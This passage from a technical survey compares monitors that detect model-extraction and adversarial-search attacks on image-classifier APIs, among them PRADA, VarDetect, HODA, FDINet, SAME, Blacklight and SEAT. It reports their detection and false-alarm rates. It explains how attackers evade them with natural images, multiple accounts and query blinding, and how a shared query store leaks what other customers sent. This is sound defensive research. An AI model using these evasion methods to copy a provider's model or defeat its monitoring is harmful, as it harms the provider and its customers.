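Computing time also grows with the stream, because PRADA has to compare each new image with more stored ones. In tests by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues on an older graphics processor, PRADA took 0.47 seconds on average with 500 queries per client. By then it had stored 471 of the 500 images, so the growing set saves little memory early on.

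Other kinds of input need a different measure of distance. Juuti and colleagues suggest decibels for audio and the sum of absolute differences for malware, but they tested only images. Liu and colleagues adapted PRADA to text, where it flagged 77.8% of windows made up entirely of attack queries and 7.3% of benign windows.

### Attacks that use natural images

W measures only the shape of the distribution of distances. If every distance in the honest client's list doubled, the numerator and denominator of W would both quadruple, and W would still be 0.996. PRADA therefore cannot detect whether a client's images have anything to do with the model's task. An attacker can send holiday photographs to a traffic-sign model without raising an alarm if the distances between them are roughly bell-shaped. The distances usually have this shape because the attacker picks the photographs from a large collection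 without altering them.

Several papers say that PRADA misses such attacks. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, which all four of PRADA's designers co-wrote, says that PRADA does not generalise to Knockoff Nets, the attack that queries a model with public photographs. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) says that PRADA cannot detect attacks that use images from outside the model's domain. Neither paper measured this, but others did.

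*D-ADD* tested PRADA against attackers who sent pictures of clothing to a digit recogniser or CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attackers' W was lower than the honest clients', but the gap was too small to tell them apart reliably. The results were similar when the attackers mixed in 10%, 20% or 30% of images from the victim's domain.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, with 500 queries per client, PRADA caught 96.7% and 94.2% of the attackers in the two perturbation attacks, but only 4.4% of those who queried with CIFAR-100 and 1.6% of those who used another public photograph collection. They also report each attack's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacker has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest client. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the two natural-image attacks on CIFAR-10 it was 0.857 and 0.766, so W carried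 some information, but not enough to catch many attackers at a threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms. On CIFAR-100, with 1,000 queries, the AUC was 0.126 and 0.277, which means that the attackers' distances were usually closer to a normal distribution than the honest clients' were, and no choice of threshold would fix this.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, ran PRADA's published code on four image classifiers against six attacks. Two of the attacks perturb real images, two choose natural images from other collections, and two train a generator to make images. With batches of 50 queries, PRADA flagged nothing, which is unsurprising because it waits for more than 100 distances. With batches of 500, it flagged the following shares:

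| Victim model | Honest batches | Two perturbation attacks | Two natural-image attacks | Two generator attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 36% | 100%, 100% | 28%, 39% | 30%, 19% |
| Traffic signs | 9% | 97%, 97% | 0%, 1% | 1%, 16% |
| Faces | 6% | 100%, 100% | 3%, 1% | 5%, 9% |
| Skin lesions | 1% | 98%, 98% | 28%, 26% | 23%, 34% |

The false alarm rate for CIFAR-10 comes from five of the six attack runs, and the paper gives 0% for the sixth. PRADA flagged natural-image attackers about as often as honest clients on CIFAR-10, less often on traffic signs and faces, and more often on skin lesions. If batches were independent, an attacker who sent ten batches of natural images (5,000 queries) to the skin-lesion model would have about a 95% chance of raising at least one alarm, compared with about 10% for an honest client.

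On CIFAR-10, with 500 queries and almost the same threshold (0.973 and 0.97), Sadeghzadeh and colleagues report false alarms for 0.05% of honest clients, while Yao and colleagues report them for 36% of honest batches. Part of the difference may come from how often they tested. PRADA's algorithm tests again after every query, so an honest stream of 500 queries has nearly 400 chances to fall below the threshold, compared with one if the test is run only at the end.

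In both tests, the attacks PRADA caught best were also often the ones that produced the worst copies. In Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' experiments, perturbation attacks with 50,000 queries made copies of the CIFAR-10 model that were 41.0% and 43.3% accurate, while the natural-image attacks reached 79.9% and 78.9%. Yao and colleagues measured how often a copy's three most likely labels included the right one. On traffic signs, Papernot's attack scored 26.8%, and PRADA flagged 97% of its batches. One of the generator attacks scored 92.7%, and PRADA flagged 1% of its batches.

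## Comparing a client's queries with the data the model was built for

PRADA does not check whether a client's images suit the model's task. The provider can, because it has the model's training images, and genuine customers should send similar ones. Several monitors use this training data as the reference for benign queries and raise an alarm when a client's queries differ too much from it.

### Sorting queries one at a time

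The most direct method is to train a second model that separates legitimate images from all others. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli and colleagues labelled the victim's training images as legitimate and 90,000 ImageNet photographs as attack queries. They took a network already trained to recognise ImageNet's categories, kept its weights unchanged and replaced its last layer with a logistic regression, which takes minutes to train on an ordinary processor. The provider puts this classifier in front of the API as a filter. It classifies each query separately and stores nothing, so spreading queries over many accounts doesn't help an attacker avoid detection.

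They tested filters for five victim models, with the victims' test images as honest queries and 10,000 other ImageNet photographs as attack queries.

| Victim model | Attack queries flagged | Honest queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eye disease | 99% | 1% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 96% | 4% |
| Bird species | 93% | 7% |
| Everyday objects (Caltech-256) | 63% | 44% |

The last filter fails because 42% of that model's 256 categories also appear in ImageNet, and no filter can tell a legitimate photograph of a teapot from an attacker's.

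A provider need not guess which public collection an attacker will use, which partly answers the objection by Pal and colleagues and Sadeghzadeh and colleagues that a real provider will not have samples of the attacker's data. When the attack queries came from OpenImages, another large public collection, the filters flagged almost exactly the same shares. But both collections hold varied natural photographs, and Atli and colleagues did not test noise, perturbed copies or images from a generator. A classifier trained to recognise ImageNet photographs has no particular reason to flag a photograph of a traffic sign with a little noise added.

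They also tried three general methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs that need no outside images for training. With each method set to let 95% of honest queries through, the best one for each model caught 99% of the ImageNet queries to the eye-disease model, 94% for traffic signs and 91% for CIFAR-10, but only 43% for birds. The best method varied from model to model, and a provider without attack samples could not know in advance which one it would be.

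Even a good filter makes too many mistakes for a provider to act on single queries. The bird filter would refuse about one honest photograph in 14. Pal and colleagues add that an alarm for every odd query would overwhelm a provider's security team. But out of 100 queries from each, the bird filter would flag about 7 from an honest client and 93 from an attacker.

Pooling a client's queries would help even the Caltech-256 filter. Out of 100 queries, it would flag on average 44 from an honest client and 63 from an attacker. With an alarm at 54 flags, about 3% of each group would be misclassified. With 500 queries per client and an alarm at 268 flags, fewer than one in 10,000 of each group would be. This assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for a client whose camera makes every picture look strange.

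### Comparing a hundred queries at once

Pal and colleagues' monitor, VarDetect, analyses a client's last 100 queries together and needs no attack data. It uses a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the code, and the code is drawn at random from the normal distributions that these describe. Training penalises differences between the image and its reconstruction, and departures of the code's distribution from a target that the designer chooses.

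An ordinary variational autoencoder has one target, but VarDetect's has two. The provider trains it on the victim's confidential training images and on a noisy copy of them. To make the copy, it blends each image x with random noise n,

x′ = τx + (1 − τ)n,

where τ sets the share of the original image, and clips the result to the valid range of pixel values. The latent code has 32 numbers. Training pulls the codes of the confidential images towards 0 in all 32, and the codes of the noisy images towards 5.

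Pal and colleagues chose plain noise over adversarial perturbations partly because earlier research had shown that detectors trained on adversarial examples are easy to fool, and partly to avoid building a detector for one particular attack. Training on noise does not determine where the codes of natural out-of-domain images will fall, so they tested this with a model of clothing images. The codes of random, perturbed and natural out-of-domain queries all lay nearer to those of the noisy images, while the codes of clothing images from classes the autoencoder had never seen lay nearer to those of the confidential images.

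The monitor keeps a queue of each client's queries. Once the queue holds 100, every new query pushes out the oldest, and the monitor compares the codes of the queue with those of the training images. If the difference exceeds the detection threshold, the monitor alerts the security team. Detection therefore takes at least 100 queries. If the monitor stores only the codes, it keeps 3,200 numbers per client.

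#### Maximum mean discrepancy

To compare the two sets of codes, VarDetect uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of samples are as distributions. It maps every sample z to a long vector of features, φ(z), averages these vectors over each set and takes the distance between the averages:

MMD(A, B) = ‖ (1/|A|) Σ φ(a) − (1/|B|) Σ φ(b) ‖

Nobody has to compute φ itself. A kernel, a function that scores how similar two samples are, gives the same answer:

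MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

The averages cover all pairs within A, all pairs within B and all pairs across the two sets. The Gaussian kernel, k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²), is 1 for identical samples and almost 0 for distant ones.

Suppose each code is a single number, σ is 1, and the training data have the codes 0 and 1. Each code has a similarity of 1 with itself and 0.607 with the other, so the average similarity within the training set is 0.803.

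- **An honest client** has the codes 0.5 and 1.5. The average within this set is also 0.803, and the average across the two sets is 0.743. MMD² is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.743 = 0.12, so the MMD is 0.35.
- **An attacker** has the codes 3 and 4. The average across the sets is only 0.039, so MMD² is 1.53 and the MMD is 1.24.
- **A second attacker** has the codes −3 and 4. Their mean is 0.5, the same as that of the training codes, so a comparison of means would find no difference. The MMD is 1.14.

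VarDetect sums five Gaussian kernels, with σ equal to 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20, to detect both small and large differences. Its scores can therefore range from 0 to √10, or about 3.2. To save computation, it draws 20 codes from the queue and 20 from the training data, computes the MMD between them, repeats this 100 times and averages the results.

As Pal and colleagues note, citing Gretton and colleagues (2012), the MMD of two samples from the same distribution tends to zero as the samples grow. With samples of only 20, an honest client also scores above zero.

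### Where VarDetect's threshold has to be

Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on models for Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), the German traffic signs (GTSR) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained each model and its autoencoder on half of the classes. One legitimate client sent test images from those classes, and another sent images from the other half. Of the three attackers, one sent random images, one sent perturbed copies of real images, and one sent natural photographs from ImageNet.

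| Threshold | Fashion-MNIST | GTSR | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Catches all attackers, flags the client with unseen classes | Catches all attackers, flags the client with unseen classes | Catches all attackers, no false alarm |
| 0.5 | Catches all attackers, no false alarm | Catches all attackers, no false alarm | Catches all attackers, no false alarm |
| 1.0 | Catches all attackers, no false alarm | Misses natural photographs | Misses natural photographs |
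| 1.5 | Catches all attackers, no false alarm | Misses natural photographs and perturbed copies | Misses natural photographs and perturbed copies |
| 2.5 | Misses all attackers | Misses all attackers | Misses all attackers |

Pal and colleagues write that a threshold of 0.5 or greater lets both legitimate clients through and catches every attacker. In their results, only 0.5 does this for all three models. At 1.0, VarDetect missed the natural photographs, which PRADA also misses, on two of the three models. At 0.25, it flagged the legitimate client with unseen classes on two of the three.

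A provider would find it hard to choose the threshold of 0.5 without this table. The provider can see how high honest clients score from its own traffic, but it needs attack queries to learn how high it can set the threshold before it misses attackers. The table has only a single yes or no for each kind of client, so it doesn't give a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues measured those rates on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. VarDetect has no rule for setting the threshold, so they used the highest score among a large set of simulated honest streams. On CIFAR-10, with 100 queries per client, the threshold was 0.283. VarDetect caught every perturbation attacker, but only 0.66% of the attackers who sent CIFAR-100 photographs and 16.58% of those who sent images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With 500 queries, the honest scores varied less and the threshold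 fell to 0.101. VarDetect then caught 73.82% of the CIFAR-100 attackers and 100% of the TinyImageNet attackers.

This is much worse than the original results at 100 queries. The choice of data probably explains part of the gap. ImageNet photographs look very different from house numbers or greyscale pictures of shirts, but CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 both contain similar small colour photographs. The threshold was also very strict, so only about one honest client in 700 raised an alarm.

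### Measuring unfamiliarity with the victim model

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues built a monitor, HODA, that uses the victim model itself, unlike VarDetect's autoencoder. It relies on the fact that, early in training, a network settles on labels for typical images while its labels for borderline images keep changing. The provider saves several snapshots of the network during training and later runs every query through all of them. A query's hardness is the number of the first snapshot from which its label stays the same.

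With five snapshots, numbered 0 to 4, a query has hardness 0 if all of them predict "ship". If the predictions are "cat", "dog", "dog", "dog", "dog", the hardness is 1. If the last snapshot's prediction differs from the one before it, the hardness is 4. The method doesn't use the correct label, so it works on queries whose true class is unknown.

How hard an image is for a network depends on how well the image matches the network's training data. Many CIFAR-10 test images are easy for a network trained on CIFAR-10, but very few are easy for one trained on CIFAR-100. Attack queries of all kinds included few easy images.

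HODA counts how many of a client's queries have each degree of hardness and compares the counts with those of normal traffic using the Pearson distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of counts. Suppose that 100 normal queries include 60, 15, 10, 8 and 7 with hardness 0 to 4, respectively. An honest client with counts of 55, 18, 12, 8 and 7 would have a distance of 0.003, while an attacker with counts of 14, 16, 20, 24 and 26 would have a distance of 1.75. For CIFAR-10 with five snapshots and 100 queries, the detection threshold was 0.044, the largest distance among 40,000 random sequences of normal queries.

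The simulated clients were the same as in the earlier test of PRADA on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. All the monitors below caught every perturbation attacker on CIFAR-10, so the table shows only the attackers who used natural photographs.

| Monitor | Queries per client | Honest clients flagged | Attackers caught, CIFAR-100 images | Attackers caught, TinyImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarDetect | 100 | 0.15% | 0.66% | 16.58% |
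| VarDetect | 500 | 0.13% | 73.82% | 100% |
| HODA, 5 snapshots | 100 | 0.01% | 93.82% | 93.86% |
| HODA, 5 snapshots | 200 | 0.02% | 99.27% | 99.15% |
| HODA, 11 snapshots | 50 | 0.02% | 99.92% | 99.73% |
| HODA, 11 snapshots | 100 | 0.02% | 100% | 100% |

With 11 snapshots and 100 queries, HODA also caught every attacker on CIFAR-100, and every attacker who sent ImageNet photographs to a bird classifier or a Caltech-256 model. On CIFAR-10, copies trained on the 100 answers an attacker had by then were 17.1% accurate, while random guessing would be 10% accurate. HODA stores only 5 or 11 counts per client, but it has to run every query through 5 or 11 networks instead of one, and a provider that kept no snapshots would have to train the model again.

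FDINet, a monitor by Yao and colleagues, compares the features of queries with those of training images. Features are the numbers that each layer of a neural network computes from an image. For every class, FDINet selects anchors, which are training images that the victim classifies with high confidence. When a query arrives, the victim predicts its class, and FDINet measures the distance between the query's features and those of each anchor of that class, at five layers. For CIFAR-10 it uses 100 anchors per class, so each query yields 500 distances. A small neural network uses these distances to decide whether to flag the query, and the client's score is the share of queries flagged in a batch. The threshold is the average score of batches from honest clients plus three standard deviations.

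With batches of 50 queries, FDINet flagged the following shares:

| Victim model | Honest batches | Two perturbation attacks | Two natural-image attacks | Two generator attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.7–4.1% | 90%, 93% | 80%, 82% | 100%, 98% |
| Traffic signs | 0% | 90%, 90% | 100%, 96% | 100%, 100% |
| Faces | 0–0.3% | 97%, 97% | 84%, 97% | 100%, 100% |
| Skin lesions | 0% | 93%, 93% | 89%, 90% | 100%, 97% |

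At the CIFAR-10 rates, an honest client who sends 1,000 queries in 20 independent batches would have a 29% to 57% chance of at least one false alarm. With batches of 500, FDINet raised no false alarms and still caught 80% to 100% of the attack batches. Here too, much of the accuracy comes from pooling queries. On traffic signs, the average share of flagged queries was as high as 44% for honest clients, compared with 96% for attackers.

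FDINet's small network needs examples of attack queries, so the objection to the ImageNet filter applies here too. Yao and colleagues trained the network on outside images. For three of the four victim models, these came from the same collection as the natural-image attackers' queries, though the images were different. Two results weaken the objection. FDINet caught most perturbation and generator attacks, although it was trained on neither. For faces, where the training images and the attackers' images came from different collections, it still caught 84% and 97% of the natural-image batches.

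Yao and colleagues also use the distances to look for accounts that work together, since queries from one attack tend to have similar distances. FDINet runs a t-test on each pair of clients and treats them as partners if their average distances don't differ significantly. In simulations with 100 clients, each sending 50,000 queries, this was more than 91% accurate. With shorter streams, the test would link many unrelated clients because it would have too few queries to detect a difference between them. It would also link honest clients with similar data.

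### Measuring reconstruction error without a history

Attackers with many accounts can evade monitors that pool queries by account. *SAME* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) returns to judging each query alone, but without using attack samples. Its detector uses a masked autoencoder, which learns to rebuild images after parts of them have been hidden. The autoencoder is trained only on the victim's training images, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

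Perturbed copies of real images are an exception, because the autoencoder rebuilds them about as well as honest queries. For these, Xie and colleagues train an auxiliary model, with the same design as the victim, to give the victim's answers when it sees the rebuilt images. The victim sees the perturbed image and the auxiliary model sees the rebuilt one, and their answers tend to differ. The anomaly score combines both signals:

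S(x) = α‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α)‖F(x) − F_aux(x̂)‖²

Here x̂ is the rebuilt image, F(x) is the victim's answer, F_aux(x̂) is the auxiliary model's answer, and α sets the balance between the two.

The detector worked well on handwritten digits. With 1,000 attack queries, the AUC for single queries was 0.93 for a perturbation attack, 0.99 for a natural-image attack and 1.00 for a generator attack. On CIFAR-10, with 6,000 attack queries, the figures were 0.81, 0.84 and 0.98. The 0.84 is from the article's results table, but its text gives 0.93.

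Two other methods, which train the victim model itself on outside images, did worse than SAME, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.72 against the natural-image attack. But SAME would still have to flag 44% of honest queries to catch 95% of that attack's queries on CIFAR-10. Refusing that many would ruin the service. A provider could reduce the errors by pooling scores by account, but it would then lose the protection against attackers with many accounts.

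### Unusual customers and well-supplied attackers

All of these detectors measure how unfamiliar a client's queries are and treat unfamiliarity as a sign of bad intent, so an honest client with unusual data looks like an attacker. Researchers also disagree on who counts as honest. Juuti and colleagues counted clients who sent Belgian road signs or Postal Service digits as honest. In Yao and colleagues' traffic-sign test, the natural-image attackers sent Chinese road signs to a model built for German ones, and FDINet flagged at least 95% of their batches. Xie and colleagues' natural-image attacker sent handwritten digits from a second collection. A detector with a high detection rate in either test would probably also flag a genuine customer who sent the same images.

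Sadeghzadeh and colleagues measured this effect for HODA by simulating 10,000 users who sent photographs from STL-10, which shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They counted these users as honest when they queried the CIFAR-10 model. HODA flagged 5.27% of them after 100 queries, compared with 0.02% of users who sent CIFAR-10 images. Raising the threshold from 0.154 to 0.25 would have removed almost all of these false alarms and missed hardly any attackers, but a provider would have to know about such customers to make that adjustment. When the same 10,000 users queried the CIFAR-100 model, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues counted them as attackers, and HODA flagged every one. Some real customers would behave the same way, for instance when trying out a new model with whatever photographs they had.

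Pal and colleagues suggest that when the security team finds that an alarm was false, the provider could add that client's queries to the autoencoder's training data. This should reduce repeated alarms for the same kind of customer. It also lets an attacker who can pass for a confused customer train the monitor to accept attack queries.

These methods can also miss attackers who have data from the victim's own domain. Atli and colleagues argue that no method based on spotting unfamiliar inputs could do better than guessing against them. They consider such attackers realistic because search engines, public research data sets and data vendors offer large amounts of unlabelled data from almost any field. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues limit their claims to attackers who have few or no images from the victim's domain.

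Suitable data also make better copies, so attackers have a reason to look for them even when no monitor is running. When Atli and colleagues used photographs of retinas to query four victim models built for other kinds of images, the copies were only 3.9% to 41.9% accurate. A detector of this kind is therefore most useful where suitable data are scarce. For example, an attacker copying an eye-disease model may need tens of thousands of retina photographs to avoid detection.

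To copy a model that recognizes everyday objects, an attacker can use almost any large collection of photographs. Atli and colleagues copied their Caltech-256 model with ImageNet photographs, and the copy was 72.2% accurate, compared with 74.6% for the original. HODA caught every ImageNet attacker on its Caltech-256 model, but the honest clients in that test all sent images from Caltech-256 itself. HODA might mistake an honest customer who sends their own photographs of teapots for an attacker.

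## Counting near-duplicate queries: similarity-based detectors

Monitors that compare a client's queries with the training data can mistake an unusual customer for an attacker. Similarity-based detectors instead count how often a client sends nearly the same input, regardless of what it shows. Perturbation attacks send many near-duplicates. Papernot's attack, for example, expands 100 real images into 6,400 by adding 63 altered versions of each original. A customer who sends thousands of unrelated photographs produces almost no near-duplicates.

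PRADA also uses the distances between queries, but it tests the shape of their distribution, which an attacker can make look benign by adding cover queries. Adding unrelated queries never lowers a count of near-duplicates. Counting near-duplicates comes from work on a different attack, in which the attacker searches for adversarial examples by querying the victim model directly.

### Catching the search for an adversarial example

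*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) considers an attacker who wants a picture of a dog that the model labels "cat". The attacker starts with a real cat picture and moves it towards the dog in small steps, keeping the label "cat" throughout. Because the API returns only labels, the attacker has to send many slight variations at each step to learn which direction preserves that label.

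Their monitor protects a CIFAR-10 classifier. A small encoder turns each image into an embedding of 256 numbers. The monitor finds the 50 closest embeddings among the client's earlier queries and averages the distances to them. If the average is below the detection threshold, it raises an alarm and clears the client's history. The provider can then ban the account immediately, or wait for a random number of queries so that the attacker can't tell which query caused the alarm.

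Using more neighbours lets the provider set a higher threshold at the same false alarm rate, which forces the attacker to spread the queries further apart. But the monitor can't raise an alarm until it has that many earlier queries, and the benefit levelled off at about 50 neighbours.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would raise an alarm if one client sent them all in random order. With 50,000 training images, that is 50 false alarms, so a provider that banned clients after one alarm would ban this one. A client who sends fewer images is less likely to cause a false alarm, because each new image has fewer earlier ones to resemble. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service may need a lower false-alarm rate.

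#### Training the encoder

Distances between pixels are a poor measure of similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding 0.05 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image barely changes how it looks but moves it by 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.77. The encoder therefore learns from pairs of images. A positive pair is an image and an altered version of it, for example rotated, cropped or brightened, and a negative pair is two different images. Training minimises

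L = ‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²),

where e₁ and e₂ are the embeddings of a positive pair, e₃ and e₄ are those of a negative pair, and m² is 10. The first term pulls altered copies together. The other pushes different images apart until they are at least √10, or about 3.16, from each other. If the positive pair is 1 apart and the negative pair is 2 apart, the loss is 1 + (10 − 4) = 7. If training moves them to 0.5 and 4, the loss falls to 0.25.

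#### How often the alarm went off

The table gives the results for five attacks. The queries and alarms are averages for making one adversarial example.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, which estimates the best direction from random nearby points | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary attack, which follows the edge between two classes | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES with random changes in brightness | 43% | 24,500 | 481 |
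| NES with images altered by an autoencoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Attack through a local substitute | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

An attacker can lose an account with each alarm. The two unmodified attacks raised an alarm about every 51 queries, the minimum for a monitor that needs 50 neighbours to raise one.

In the third and fourth attacks, the attacker alters each query so that it looks new to the monitor but keeps its label, a technique that Chen and colleagues call query blinding. The monitor raised far more alarms with the encoder than with pixel distances, which produced only 60 alarms against the brightness changes and 12 against the autoencoder.

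The last attack is the closest to model extraction. The attacker queries points scattered around one image, far enough apart that they are unlikely to raise an alarm, and trains a small substitute model on the answers. The attack seldom succeeded, but it raised an alarm only about once every 100 queries.

Storing the history is cheap. A client who sent 1,800 queries a minute, the limit on Google's image service at the time, would send 10.8 million in 100 hours. The embeddings of those queries would take up 5.5 gigabytes and cost the provider about $0.14 a month to store.

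### Comparing queries across all accounts

Banning an account does little to stop an attacker who has hundreds more. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with every query any client has sent since the last reset, which happens every day or two. The detector refuses a query that matches an earlier one but leaves the account open, so a false alarm denies an honest client one answer.

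A store for all clients has to be fast to search. On the researchers' server, comparing one photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with a million others took 23 minutes. Blacklight compares short fingerprints instead, which it makes as follows:

1. It rounds the pixel values to a few coarse levels, which removes very small changes.
2. It writes the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
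3. It puts each run through a one-way hash function, which turns it into a number that nobody can feasibly turn back into pixels. The function also uses a secret value that the provider changes at each reset.
4. It sorts the hashes by size and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.

Two images match if their fingerprints share more than a set number of hashes, such as 25. One changed value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so the fingerprint hardly changes. If a share q of the values, scattered at random, still differs after rounding, a 20-value run stays the same with probability (1 − q)²⁰, which is 82% for q = 1% but 12% for q = 10%. Matching therefore works much better for slight alterations than for large ones.

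This was enough for the five attacks that Li and colleagues tested. Blacklight usually flagged an attack after two to six queries, and after fewer than 40 on average for the Boundary attack. It flagged more than 90% of the queries in every attack except Boundary. Because it refused the queries it flagged, persistent attackers never succeeded. They succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the monitor by Chen and colleagues, which flagged less than 2% of attack queries.

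These results don't carry over directly to model extraction. An adversarial example has to look like the original image, so the attacker can't avoid sending some queries that are close together. In Blacklight's tests, consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer than random pairs of ImageNet photographs. An attacker who is copying a model can send any informative input, so their queries don't have to be close together.

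Neither defence was designed to detect extraction. Li and colleagues exclude attacks that use a substitute model, and recommend resisting those attacks by training the victim model on adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defence fails if an attacker extracts the model, and suggest exploring stateful methods to detect extraction.

### SEAT

*SEAT* (Similarity Encoder by Adversarial Training; Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) applied the idea to model extraction. It embeds each query, counts the pairs of similar queries within an account and flags the account if there are too many.

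The 2019 encoder learned from a fixed list of alterations, such as rotations and changes in brightness. A perturbation attack changes pixels in other ways, and small changes can fool an encoder just as they fool a classifier. Two nearly identical images could therefore have distant embeddings, and the monitor would not count them as near-duplicates. Chen and colleagues had already suggested training the encoder against a network trained to fool it.

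Adversarial training deals with this problem by looking for the worst case during training. For an encoder E and an image x, each round searches for the small change δ that moves the embedding furthest, and then adjusts the encoder to reduce that movement:

minimise over E: the maximum, over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of ‖E(x) − E(x + δ)‖²

Here ε limits the size of the change. Training still needs a term that keeps different images apart, because otherwise the encoder could give every image the same embedding. If training succeeds, no change smaller than ε can move an image's embedding far from the original's.

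#### Setting the thresholds

SEAT needs one threshold for how close two queries must be to count as similar, and another for how many similar pairs are too many. Suppose each embedding is a single number, two queries are similar if their embeddings are less than 1 apart, and a client's queries have the embeddings 2, 9, 9.4, 9.7 and 15. Three of the ten pairs are similar. Ten variations of one picture would produce 45 similar pairs, so the count rises quickly when a client keeps sending versions of the same input.

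The count also rises for busy honest clients, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of queries. A client who sends 1,000 queries makes 499,500 pairs, and one who sends 10,000 makes about 50 million. If one in a million pairs looks similar by chance, the expected counts are 0.5 and 50. A fixed limit of 20 similar pairs would almost never flag the smaller client but would nearly always flag the larger one. The provider has to adjust the limit to the length of the stream or count pairs within batches of a fixed size.

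*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses batches of 50 queries in its version of SEAT. It sets the similarity threshold using pairs of benign queries, and uses 16 benign batches to determine how many similar pairs are normal. The detector raises an alarm if a batch has unusually many similar pairs or unusually few, since some attackers may send unusually varied prompts. Sixteen batches are too few to show how unusual customers behave. The benchmark measures false alarms on only four more benign batches, so even if none raised an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 53%.

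Better calibration can't remove the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of encoders. The paper analyzes searches for adversarial examples, but similarity-based extraction detectors face the same trade-off.

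#### How soon SEAT can raise an alarm

With a limit of 20 similar pairs, the detector would raise an alarm on Papernot's attack by roughly query 121, about when PRADA raised its alarm on digits. The attack's 100 seed images are unrelated, so they should produce no similar pairs. Each later image is one small step from its parent, so it adds at least one pair if the encoder works as intended.

SEAT can fail when batches are small. Yao and colleagues tested it against the same six image attacks as PRADA, and it failed to detect them with batches of 50 queries, possibly because a batch that small contains few images with the same parent. In tests by Liu and colleagues, SEAT's performance on text varied widely between data sets.

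### Attacks without near-duplicates

If an attacker sends 30,000 different ImageNet photographs, SEAT finds almost no near-duplicates. A better encoder would not help, because the photographs are different. The same is true of any attacker with enough natural data, including images from the victim's own domain.

Natural images also made better copies than perturbed images in PRADA's tests, and Pal and colleagues found the same for a clothing classifier with no monitor running. With 100,000 queries, copies made with natural images scored 79% to 83%, against 64% to 72% for perturbed ones. A monitor that only catches perturbation attacks could therefore lead an attacker to use a more effective method.

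Some honest clients send near-duplicates. The self-driving car that photographs one road sign 30 times would trigger false alarms here too, as would a customer who crops a photograph and tries again. Li and colleagues argue that such similarity is rare among benign queries, but their benign images came from research data sets, which contain far fewer retries and video frames than a real service would receive.

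### The privacy cost of a shared store

SEAT, PRADA and HODA each analyse one account at a time, according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026). In Papernot's attack, each of the 100 seeds grows into a family of 64 images, counting the seed itself. An attacker with 64 accounts can send one image from each family through each account, so every account sends 100 unrelated images and has no similar pairs. A monitor that stored queries from all accounts together would have all 64 members of every family and would find the matches.

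But a shared store can reveal what other clients have sent. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with Blacklight in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. A snooper sends an image and sees whether the system refuses it. A refusal means someone has probably already sent that image or one very like it. The researchers simulated users who had sent 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, then tested those images and 1,000 others. The system refused every image that a user had sent and none of the others.

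Someone who has a copy of a patient's X-ray could use this to find out whether a hospital had just sent it to a diagnostic service. Blacklight's one-way hashes protect the images if someone steals the stored hashes, but they don't prevent this leak, because the refusal itself reveals that the X-ray was sent.

To exploit the leak, the snooper needs the image or a close copy, and can learn only about queries made since the last reset. The snooper can usefully test each image only once between resets, because the test adds the image to the store.

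Debenedetti and colleagues found no extraction detector that pooled queries across users, and warn that such a detector would have a similar leak. The leak would be slower if the detector raised an alarm only after many matches. A snooper would have to send enough near-duplicates to bring an account just below the limit, then send the image they were testing and see whether the provider closed the account. They could lose an account with each test. Delaying bans would slow the snooper but not hide the result, since they could send unrelated queries until the delay ended.

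Pooling also increases false matches. If one in 10 million benign pairs looks similar by chance, a new query has a 0.01% chance of matching something in a history of 1,000 queries, but nearly a 10% chance in a shared store of a million. To avoid these matches, the provider would need a much stricter similarity threshold, which would miss larger perturbations. Popular images would cause false matches even then, because two customers may send the same news photograph.

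A provider could instead pool only accounts that it already has reason to connect. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* mentions an earlier suggestion to link accounts through their IP addresses and query patterns. This would expose fewer customers to the leak, but an attacker who carefully kept the accounts separate would avoid being linked.

Pooling queries from all accounts is easier to justify for detecting searches for adversarial examples, because those attackers can't avoid sending near-duplicates. Against model extraction, pooling would catch attackers who split a perturbation attack over many accounts but not those who use natural images, and every customer would lose some privacy.

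## Experiments on text queries to language models

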